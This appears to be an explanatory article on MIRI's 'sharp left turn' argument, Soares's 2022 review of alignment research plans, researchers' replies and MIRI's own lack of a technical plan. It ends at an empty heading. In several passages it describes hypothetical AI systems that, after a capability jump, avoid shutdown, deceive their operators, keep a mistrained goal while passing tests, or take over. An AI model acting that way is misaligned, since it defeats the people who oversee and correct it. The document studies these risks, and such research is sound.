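# The reply that no alignment agenda, MIRI's included, handles sudden capability generalization

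## The charge against alignment plans and the reply to it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each have an alignment agenda, which is a research programme or company plan for doing this. Independent researchers have their own agendas. Critics led by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that nearly all of these agendas would fail if a system's abilities suddenly spread to domains far from its training. One reply is that MIRI has no technical plan that would work in that case either. The exchange bears on whether a developer who hears the criticism has any reason to change course.

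MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research turned to that. It became MIRI in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into warning the public and governments.

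In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. The book became a bestseller, and a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

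### Sudden capability generalization

A developer trains an AI system by giving it tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The tasks cover only some situations. In all others, the system's behaviour depends on generalization, which is how what it learned carries over to new situations. Its skills may not carry over as far as the good behaviour the developer trained into it, such as answering honestly or letting an operator switch it off, or they may carry over further.

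In sudden capability generalization, a system's abilities quickly spread to domains far from its training, while its trained good behaviour fails to carry over. Nate Soares called this the "sharp left turn" in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He guessed that some team would eventually get a system able to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without any training in its most skilled feats. Humans, similarly, reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter, is one way such a jump could happen, but it is not what Soares meant by the term. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

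Soares illustrates the event with a fictional company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in video games and simulations. They find it easy to get a system to pursue an objective described in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being shut down, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, to teach it to limit side effects. When they give it moral dilemmas, it learns the right answers as readily as it learns anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply. If the staff had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, that training would still work, because it teaches accurate thinking. But the shutdown training fails, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

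Soares attributes the difference to the fact that many situations push a system toward general competence and few push it toward the intended goal. Counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic, and very different training tasks likewise teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make workable plans. Soares calls competence an "attractor well", a state that systems slide into from many starting points. But competence doesn't determine what a system will use it for, and he sees no comparable well that draws a system toward the goal its developers prefer.

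Yudkowsky had made the point in terms of feedback, in a passage quoted at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025). Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, which show up in its score, but a wrong goal may not produce any errors. Two systems might both accept shutdown throughout training, one because it has come to defer to its operators and the other because accepting shutdown earned high scores. Since they behave identically, they get the same score, and training has no basis for selecting one over the other. The difference would appear only in a situation that training never covered.

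Two more steps make the argument stronger than pointing to a lack of guarantees. First, growing competence works against the trained restraints, because a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it is still running, and a good planner will recognize this. Second, much of the new competence may come from outside training. In a July 2022 follow-up, Soares pointed out that a huge share of what modern people can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. If an AI similarly gains skills by building on its own discoveries, the developer's scoring process will no longer adjust its goal as its skills grow.

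The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The apes it shaped did not know this. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which was enough to spread their genes in the environment where they lived. Their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction and could, in principle, have started to eat and mate for the sake of fitness, but they invented condoms instead. Their ability to reason extended to everything from farming to space flight, yet fitness never became their goal, even though selection had favoured it for millions of years.

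Even people who share the worry disagree about how far the analogy reaches. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, so he uses a story about a designer instead. A demigod named Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and installs drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She checks that people with these drives reproduce well in the Africa of that time, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, hormonal birth control and people who take drugs to change the appetites she gave them. People don't bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as they would if they cared about fitness above all. Ev's tests were sound for the world she tested in, but humans then changed that world and created many options that weren't there when she tested their drives. Byrnes expects an AI that can invent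 new ideas and technology to do the same. He also grants that there is a large difference, since Ev was away the whole time, whereas developers can watch their systems and step in.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a small present-day example of good behaviour that fades with distance from training. Researchers trained models on documents meant to shape how aligned their behaviour would be. The training affected results on tests close to those documents, but the effect shrank on tests further away. On more realistic chat and agent tasks, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. This is an early result about one training method. It involved no leap in ability, so it bears only on the half of Soares's claim that concerns good behaviour.

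Evidence from today's systems is harder to find for the whole claim, as Soares himself says. He said in advance that he would not be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answer other questions, since a system can know what people want to hear without aiming at it. A proper technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a jump could perhaps change it too, though he could not specify the levels. He conceded that this is awkward, because people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. The researchers whose plans he later reviewed disagreed about how likely the jump is and whether it would be as abrupt as he expects.

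### What follows for developers' plans

Soares says that to meet the problem, a plan would have to keep a system aligned through the jump in capability or make it aligned afterwards. He charges that the field's approaches "nearly all assume this problem away, or direct their attention elsewhere". A developer trains a system to behave well, tests it, fixes the problems the tests reveal, and moves on to a more capable system. If the system stops behaving well at the jump, success at every earlier stage gives little assurance about what happens there. People at MIRI claim that such work is insufficient, not that it is worthless.

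MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, applies this argument to the industry's standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. This training shapes behaviour in the situations that the raters see. MIRI compares the result to a tiger that a trainer has taught not to eat him. The tiger has learned to connect certain acts with certain results, but it has not come to care about the trainer's survival. MIRI also argues that tests cannot settle whether a system is safe, because a system with no real chance to seize power is in a different position from one that has the chance. Developers would have to get it right the first time a system had that chance, with no opportunity to learn from a failure.

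Yudkowsky and Soares discuss specific companies' ideas in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Elon Musk's company xAI proposed to build an AI that seeks truth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training a model to produce truthful-sounding output is not a way to make it care about truth later. They say much the same about the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal for AI that submits to human guardrails. They raise a further objection to having AI systems do the alignment research, an idea they find at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. They argue that an AI able to solve so hard a problem would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and that the people checking its work could not reliably tell a correct solution from a flawed one or a trap.

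### The tu quoque reply

MIRI has also asked companies to publish their plans. In December 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote, on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, that they disagreed with OpenAI's newly published approach but strongly supported its decision to publish one. He challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Someone who asks for a plan and then criticizes it can expect to be asked what he would do himself. The *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") reply is to tell someone who says a developer's plan fails that "your plan does not handle this either".

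People who reply that no alignment agenda, MIRI's included, handles sudden capability generalization may mean that the charge against their plan is false, that the critic has no standing to make it, or that the plan is still the best one available.

Someone who rejects the charge takes the failure of every agenda, MIRI's included, as a sign that the test is wrong, perhaps because sudden capability generalization will not occur. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) argues that the human case gives no reason to expect it. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, humans shot ahead because they could pass on ideas far better than other animals, and language models already take in ideas on a human scale, so that particular jump is not still to come. Others doubt that an AI's goals would lag behind its capabilities, because knowing what one wants is usually easier than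 knowing how to get it. Byrnes notes that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. On this view, an AI that has learned human preferences can apply them to questions well beyond its own skills.

In a related objection, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not supply the evidence for so definite a title. Clara Collier, who had criticized the book, wrote in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that its case for certain failure depends on today's techniques telling us nothing about later systems. Her comment bears on the premise, here called the continuity assumption, that AI abilities will grow without large jumps, so that lessons from today's systems apply to the next ones. Answering these objections requires evidence on how abilities and trained behaviour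 generalize.

The complaint about standing is that a critic with no plan of his own is in no position to fault other people's plans, especially if he helped to create the danger. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) contains material that could support this complaint, though it is about the book rather than the tu quoque reply. The review links Yudkowsky to Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind, which helped to start the AI race that Yudkowsky had warned against. It also recalls a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of general AI. No experiment on AI could settle this complaint, because it depends on whether a critic's record or lack of an alternative has any bearing on whether the plan works.

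A person can also accept that the charge may be true, without criticizing whoever makes it, and still defend the plan as the best available. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a similar position in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example, and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines many technical and political measures, each of which helps somewhat, including ways to slow AI down. He does not see why anyone should be confident that all such work is insufficient and that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. Answering him requires comparing the plan with the alternatives, including not building the system.

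MIRI grants that it has no technical plan that would still work after capabilities suddenly generalize, and says that nobody should build superintelligence until it can be done safely. Since one company's restraint would not stop the others, MIRI calls for a verified international halt to work that makes general AI more capable. According to its *Summary* (2026), the halt would have to be lasting, global and enforceable.

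A halt goes further than a slowdown, which only reduces the pace of frontier development. It also differs from a controlled takeoff, or "Plan A", the proposal that states agree to end the race and then advance AI slowly, using supervised AI systems for safety research.

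## Soares's 2022 review of research plans, and the researchers' answers

A month after he described sudden capability generalization, Soares looked at whether anyone was working on it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares 2022), he reviewed about a dozen research proposals and concluded that most of them would not help. In much of the review, Soares writes a short speech for an imaginary version of a researcher and then replies to it. He warned that the imaginary researchers were probably cruder than the real ones, and that he had shown only a few of these dialogues to the researchers themselves. He also praised everyone on the list for trying. Several of the researchers answered in the comments.

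### The test

Soares mainly asks what would follow if a plan did everything its author hopes for, rather than how likely it is to work. He counts a plan as addressing the problem if its success would mean that a system still pursues something its developers chose after the jump in capabilities, even if he expects the research to fail. If success would leave that question open, the plan misses the problem, though it may be useful for other things.

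To show how far the field has to go, Soares considers a deliberately pointless goal, an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is an easier target than any useful one because diamond has a simple definition (carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice) and the system would not need to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from its operators. Soares thinks that nobody knows how to build even this. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many training environments, but he expects it to pursue something else after the jump in capabilities, as humans did when they invented birth control. He would consider it an enormous advance if developers could keep a highly capable system directed at any one thing they chose.

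One commenter doubted that diamond is the easier case, because the details of a solution might depend on which values the developers want to load. Good work on teaching an AI human values might then be no help in specifying a simple goal, and a plan could fail the diamond version of the test but still keep a useful system pursuing its intended goal. The objection to the example is fair, but one can still ask of any plan whether its own intended goal would survive the jump in capabilities.

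### Truthful AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors had proposed that developers hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Soares's imaginary Cotton-Barratt argues that if an AI is generally truthful, its operators can ask it, while there is still time to act, whether it is plotting to deceive them and how to fix the problem.

Soares replies that the proposal assumes what alignment research is trying to achieve. Somebody still has to make the system truthful and keep it truthful through the jump in capabilities. He also argues that truth is a much harder target than diamond. To define it, a developer has to say what the operators believe, which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulative, and what an honest speaker may leave out. The proposal would make progress only if some feature of truthfulness made it more likely than other goals to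 survive, and Soares had seen Cotton-Barratt argue for such a feature only when pressed in person.

Cotton-Barratt mostly agreed. He wrote that the truthfulness work was never an attempt at the hard part of alignment. He hoped that a social norm of truthful AI would help society deal with hard problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. The main writer of the paper's appendix on alignment added that making very capable systems truthful would involve many of the same difficulties as aligning them.

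The proposal does not handle the jump, as Soares said, but he was wrong to treat it as a plan for doing so. Cotton-Barratt accepted that people could berate him for working on something else. He did so because he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and he feared that attacking it too early would produce work he would later think had missed the point. He compared his approach to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who preferred to build up general understanding around a problem until it could be solved.

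### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, was working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to find out what an AI knows, including what it does not tell its operators. As Soares describes the plan, developers train a second system, the reporter, alongside the main AI. The reporter reveals when the main AI starts to contemplate deception. A third system then uses that knowledge to provoke the bad behaviour during training, so that training can remove it.

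Soares sees two problems. The first is that much of the AI's new skill may come from outside training. If so, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may not correct a bad motive quickly enough, even when the motive is exposed to it.

The second is that the reporter may stop understanding what it reports on. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. This person learns to decode the visual cortex and keeps up well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools made for decoding visual images are of little use for reading thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be extremely capable. It would presumably have gone through its own jump in capability, and the developers would need a way to keep it honest, which is the truthful AI problem again.

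Christiano disputed both points. He agreed that abilities might come from outside gradient descent, for example if an AI searched internally for plans that work or reasoned about how to think better, but he did not find any of these possibilities fatal. He argued that an AI that is aligned when it starts to improve its own thinking will want to stay aligned, and will treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem to solve. If humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, he suggested, they would have shaped their culture to serve that goal. He conceded that an aligned AI might try to stay aligned and fail. As for the reporter, ARC assumed an accurate one at one step of training, rather than an AI that has to decode a finished alien mind, and asked how to find an accurate reporter after the next step, when the main system has changed only slightly.

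Christiano's first answer works if the system really has the goal its developers intended by the time its abilities take off. Soares expects it only to behave as though it did, in which case it would preserve the wrong goal just as carefully while improving itself. ELK might help developers tell these two cases apart, but only if the reporter already works. A commenter who spoke for the ELK researchers went further than Christiano and said that ELK was not meant to address the jump at all. It was meant to help developers specify the right goal, which is a separate problem from whether a system adopts the goal it is trained for.

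### Interpretability and natural abstractions

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Soares wholeheartedly supported it and thought humanity should put more effort into it. But he believed it would solve this problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the jump, the AI's design happened to make it easy to direct at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding of the system to direct it. He was sceptical of all three. He also thought researchers were aiming at much easier targets, which they could reach without coming near the ambitious ones.

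Bensinger explained the point further in reply to a reader's comment that neuroscientists learn about human brains from animal ones. He thought a perfect understanding of earlier systems would have some use. Someone who understood a chimpanzee's reasoning deeply enough could tell roughly what it was thinking and check that it was pursuing the right goals. But he thought most interpretability work wasn't aiming for that level of understanding. He also thought that once somebody builds the equivalent of a human, there will be little time to learn how it differs from a chimpanzee before the technology spreads.

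Soares's favorite proposal from outside MIRI was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, which follows from the mathematics of the world rather than from the mind that holds them. For example, "tree" might be a useful concept for almost any intelligence that has to deal with forests. If Wentworth is right, researchers who understood the format could find the concepts inside an AI even after it had changed radically, and might pick out the ones they want it to pursue. Soares did not believe the key hypothesis in the form the plan needs, but he welcomed the work because it would solve a large part of the problem if the hypothesis turned out to be true.

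In Soares's dialogue, the imaginary Wentworth then admits that he mostly works on describing human values instead. The real Wentworth said this was wrong, and that he was spending most of his time on how abstractions end up represented inside thinking systems. He wanted tests on existing systems and theorems that would extend to new kinds of system, and noted that this looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability. The correction matters for Soares's tally because Soares had written that no one was currently spending much time on natural abstractions.

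### Which plans attack the problem

In a footnote, Soares sorted the proposals by what they would achieve if they succeeded.

| Soares's judgement | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Attack a part of the problem | About three that MIRI supported |
| Could help if they succeed far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions, and perhaps sufficiently ambitious interpretability |
| Might make AI slightly safer if other work solves the main problem | Current interpretability, concept extrapolation |
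| Assume the problem away or try to avoid it | Truthful AI, ELK, AI services, political coordination and at least five others |

ELK is in the last row because Soares thinks it assumes that abilities grow through slow training. He says the same of Vivek Hebbar's argument that every training step makes a system a little more capable and a little better aligned.

Other plans in that row try to avoid the alignment problem because it may be too hard to solve. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into separate services, each of which does a limited job and has no goals of its own for the future. People might then use these services to make the world safe before anyone builds a more dangerous system. Soares expected such services to be either too weak to matter or so capable that one of them would pose the whole alignment problem. Political coordination is another such plan, and in 2022 he thought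 it was out of reach. He was glad that some people were trying to avoid the problem, but he did not count their work as an attempt to solve it.

Soares's sorting depends heavily on how he reads each plan, as the case of concept extrapolation shows. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were developing it, asked him to use their own words instead of an imaginary dialogue. They wanted an AI's goal to update whenever its picture of the world changes, so that each gain in capability brings a gain in alignment. Armstrong's example was an image classifier trained on faces with captions that always match the expression. When shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the classifier should detect that its training data fits two rules and ask its operators which one they meant.

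Soares thought this worth doing, but could not see how it would make an AI pursue any chosen concept after its capabilities suddenly generalized. Armstrong answered that asking the operators was a minor part of the method, and apologized for again failing to explain it. The proposal's stated aim, at least, was to address exactly the failure that Soares describes.

Michael Cohen, another commenter, named a candidate the review had left out. He had designed an agent that provably will not try to kill everyone if a certain parameter is high enough, and that will provably at least match human intelligence eventually. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Nobody could run the design as it stood, and it might need an enormously long training period. Cohen considered these computer science problems and thought the underlying idea was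 sound. His work shows what a stronger guarantee could look like, though a developer could not have adopted it in place of an existing plan.

### MIRI's own research

Soares's criticism extended to research that MIRI supported. He credited a few people whom MIRI supported, among them Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, with studying confusing features of thought that bear on how to direct a mind. But at the pace of the previous decade, he expected such research to take a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years, and said he "wasn't all that good at it". He also acknowledged that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he considered relevant and new, so it was no coincidence that he rated MIRI-supported work highly.

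Soares grants much of the tu quoque reply in these remarks. The MIRI-supported projects pass his test because of what they would achieve if they succeeded, but he did not expect them to succeed in time. In 2022 he already thought that MIRI had no working solution.

At the time, Soares was mostly criticizing where the field put its effort. He called the problem "normally hard" and said that very few people were working on it. If two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches, each of which would solve the problem if it worked, he would have started to think the odds were favourable, even while doubting each one. Someone can make this criticism without having a solution.

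It is also possible for a plan to pass the test. Natural abstractions would go a long way toward passing it if Wentworth's hypothesis were true. This weakens the suggestion that the test must be unreasonable because everybody's plans fail it. On Soares's account, the plans failed in 2022 partly because of the research topics the field chose, and it could have chosen others.

### What the researchers answered

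Soares's review used one imaginary speaker to represent both Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo. The speaker's plan was to train the system, watch for hidden bad goals and hope for the best. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured did not engage much with sudden capability generalization. He said this was mostly because he did not expect it, and he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect. He summarized his own plan as strengthening oversight as far as possible, so that developers can detect problems in both a system's behaviour and its reasoning.

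Shah traced the disagreement to a claim he attributed to Soares, that there is roughly one natural structure for general competence and nearly any general AI will end up with it. Shah thought that if several structures are possible and the dangerous one is only the default, strong oversight during training might lead to a different one. Oversight could then prevent the jump in capabilities from taking its dangerous form, even if it could do little after the jump.

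Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Like Soares, he wanted more people to work on scenarios where alignment is hard. But he thought useful ideas might come from directions nobody had considered, and he was unsure how far beyond human level a system would be when the jump in capabilities came. He recognized that an appeal to unknown ideas is frustrating to argue against because it can't be disproved.

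Christiano's general objection was that Soares had not described the problem precisely enough to work on. ARC's method was to write down specific ways in which an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or trial-and-error learning in a new environment. For each one, it asked whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far, and it added any gap to a list of problems. Christiano knew of no strategy that overcame all the concrete difficulties and failed only because of a sudden jump in capabilities, because existing strategies failed in more basic ways. He suspected that the vagueness of Soares's argument hid fatal flaws. He had spent enough time around MIRI to think he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it.

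Wentworth took Soares's side. He argued that stating the problem accurately may itself be the hard part, and that a researcher who works only on the difficulties he can already describe will miss it. He likened ignoring a pattern until one can state it exactly to claiming to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial has reported. Christiano answered that he was asking only for examples, not a formal statement, because any deeper pattern should show up in particular cases. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known type of attack while a sceptic complains that security is hard in general.

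Christiano's demand is reasonable for a research group choosing its next project. It gives a developer less reassurance, because a danger can be real before anyone has described it well.

A reader commenting on *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* objected to its format, saying they would have been embarrassed to criticize imaginary paraphrases instead of what researchers had published. Another reader replied that checking every dialogue would have been too much work for so broad a review, and asked who had been misrepresented. Wentworth, Armstrong, and the ELK researchers all had corrections, but Cotton-Barratt and Shah confirmed the review's main point about their own work, that it was not aimed at sudden capability generalization.

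These answers differ in whether they dispute the charge. The chance that a plan fails because of a jump is the chance that the jump happens, multiplied by the chance that the plan fails if it does:

P(jump and failure) = P(jump) × P(failure | jump)

Shah and Ngo argue that a sudden jump in capabilities is unlikely. Christiano argues that nobody has shown that the plan would be likely to fail in one. Replying that MIRI has no plan either changes neither probability. If a developer accepts Ngo's 20% estimate for a jump and thinks that the plan would certainly fail in one, the risk from this source is 20%, whether or not MIRI's research would fail too.

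### How likely the jump is

Soares had remarked in *A central AI alignment problem* that one sure way to avoid tackling the hard problem is not to believe in it. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the problem is likely, so that claim needs a separate argument.

Pope made the most detailed case against the evolutionary argument in a 2023 essay. Pope estimated that a human brain, at two updates a second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning died with the individual. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope argued that humans advanced suddenly because culture made this large amount of previously lost learning usable. AI developers have no similar untapped source, in Pope's view, because they already put most of their computing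 power into training one large model instead of searching over millions of small ones.

Pope still thought rapid progress was possible, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they seek out new training data. He expected alignment techniques to carry over in both cases. He listed eight such techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and did not expect the techniques and the advances to conflict badly. Humans made those advances one at a time, so the list is weak evidence about a system that improves itself.

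In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes replied that Pope had explained only part of human progress. People generate and pass on ideas, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes argued that the models available in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, but a model's correction lasted only for one conversation unless developers trained it again. He expected later systems to acquire the full ability, and he identified that transition with the sharp left turn.

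This version is less abrupt than the name suggests. Byrnes guessed that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expected people to waste the time. When a commenter pointed to the gradual improvement of language models, he answered that humans have essentially the same brains as 100,000 years ago, yet went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outside designer upgrading them. Since the transition had not happened yet, he said, the behaviour of existing models could not settle whether alignment would survive it. But observers can watch for the kind of system his argument describes, one that keeps learning on its own in fields where no outside check supplies the right answer. His judgement that no such system existed yet applies only to the models of early 2025.

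*Sharp Left Turn*, an essay defending the idea, likewise says that many people misread Soares as observing that capabilities have so far generalized better than alignment. It says he was describing specific processes that would cause the failure. If so, smooth progress so far is weaker evidence against him than it looks, unless those processes were already at work during it.

Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has kept his view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he called an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next "pretty unlikely". He said AI had progressed fairly smoothly, and developers could roughly predict the gains from the computing power and labour they put in. He thought that AI doing AI research could one day make progress very fast in calendar time, but still gradual relative to those inputs. However, he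 thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a good deal between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, notes that he said these opinions are his alone.

Progress that is smooth relative to computing power may still leave people very little time to test each new system. And if good behaviour can shift without any leap in ability, a developer cannot assume that alignment will be predictable because capabilities are. Shah concludes that a developer whose safety argument relies on a model's good intentions must test for them before release. Soares would answer that a system's behaviour in such tests stops being informative once its capabilities jump.

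Christiano has moved toward expecting a period of fast progress soon. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. This is the first of the two routes Pope had allowed for, and it does not require the single natural structure of competence that Shah doubted. The speed of progress is therefore a less important point of disagreement than it was in 2022. Researchers still disagree about whether trained good behaviour will hold while systems improve that quickly, and whether developers will be able to tell in time if it does not.

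## MIRI's admission that it has no alignment plan

Five months after Soares reviewed the researchers' plans, Bensinger, on behalf of MIRI, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish alignment plans, as OpenAI had just done. OpenAI's approach relied on AI systems that are not fully aligned to help align more capable ones. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that people inside them had various plans but had not agreed on one. Bensinger had not checked with the companies first and said he hoped all of this was wrong.

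MIRI wanted projects to write plans, though it did not expect events to follow them, because writing a plan makes a project's staff put their crucial assumptions in one place, where they can notice contradictions and see when new evidence undermines an assumption. Yudkowsky invited readers to criticize OpenAI's approach before he and Soares did. One reader spent about two hours on it and objected that OpenAI had offered no predictions that could show its assumptions were wrong, and no procedure for changing course if they were.

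Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. Bensinger recommended that groups already building ever more capable AI aim for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI soon afterwards. He wrote that MIRI itself had no plan for solving alignment: "we don't currently have one". Yudkowsky and Soares were explaining their views to others and watching for promising ideas. If an idea had even "a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, MIRI made sure that it got funding, and several ideas had that much hope. Bensinger expected MIRI to put everything it had behind any idea that showed a significant amount of hope, but none had done so yet.

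### The research behind the answer

MIRI had spent most of the previous decade on alignment research. Its first agenda, published in 2014, set out what it called agent foundations. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical account of real AI systems, which are part of the world they reason about and much smaller than it. Such a system has to reason about itself, and some of its parts may work against others. Standard theory instead treats a decision-maker as separate from its surroundings, with fixed channels for what it observes and does.

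MIRI's researchers did not expect anyone to learn how to build an aligned AI from their mathematics. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he was no longer puzzled. One of MIRI's results, logical induction, did something similar for mathematical uncertainty. It describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. AI engineers had no use for it, and Soares said it was not meant to be useful to them. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory.

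In 2017 MIRI added a more ambitious programme, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. They built software to test their intuitions, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as a rare kind of mathematician. If the programme had succeeded, developers would not have had to guess a system's goal from its behaviour, the weakness Soares finds in most other plans.

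MIRI kept nearly all of this work private. Soares feared that a real understanding of how to direct an AI might also help people build more capable ones. He had also noticed that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. He accepted that secrecy had drawbacks, including less scientific feedback from outside and less for donors to judge. In November 2018 he was optimistic and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

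The project lasted about two more years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because it believed that the arrival of general AI set a deadline for the field, and that a group making slow enough progress should give up and look for something faster. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

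This decision concerned the 2017 programme. Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale, and in 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world. Michael Cohen's safety proof depended on the assumption that an agent's hypotheses do include it. But Soares would soon estimate that research of this kind was about a century away from success.

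In the discussion of a later fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and their costs, and doubted that secrecy was a good basis for asking the public for money. A MIRI employee replied with a personal assessment. The employee called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, and said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

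The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the 2017 programme failed because alignment is hard or because MIRI approached it badly. Soares did not know either. MIRI said that losing hope in its own research had not made it more hopeful about anyone else's. That is reasonable, since the failure of one approach does not improve another. But the failure counts somewhat against MIRI's ability to predict which research will succeed, since its staff had been so hopeful in 2018.

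MIRI still supports technical work in 2026, but most of what it has published recently serves its political aim. On its research page, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, MIRI describes its current focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. In August and September, its Technical Governance Team wrote about compute verification (ways to check how people are using AI chips). The team also studied whether limits based on the size of a training run will still work as developers use more computing power to run their systems after training. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, lists six of the team's papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

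Some staff also work on alignment itself. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba describes returning to technical work after managing MIRI's communications team and helping to launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a commenter was surprised that MIRI would invest in alignment research while calling for a halt, the answer was that it had never stopped doing so. The discussion also mentions natural abstractions, the programme outside MIRI that Soares had liked best in 2022. A lack of money does not explain why this work has a lower priority than the halt. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from another donor early in the year.

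### Whether only builders owe a plan

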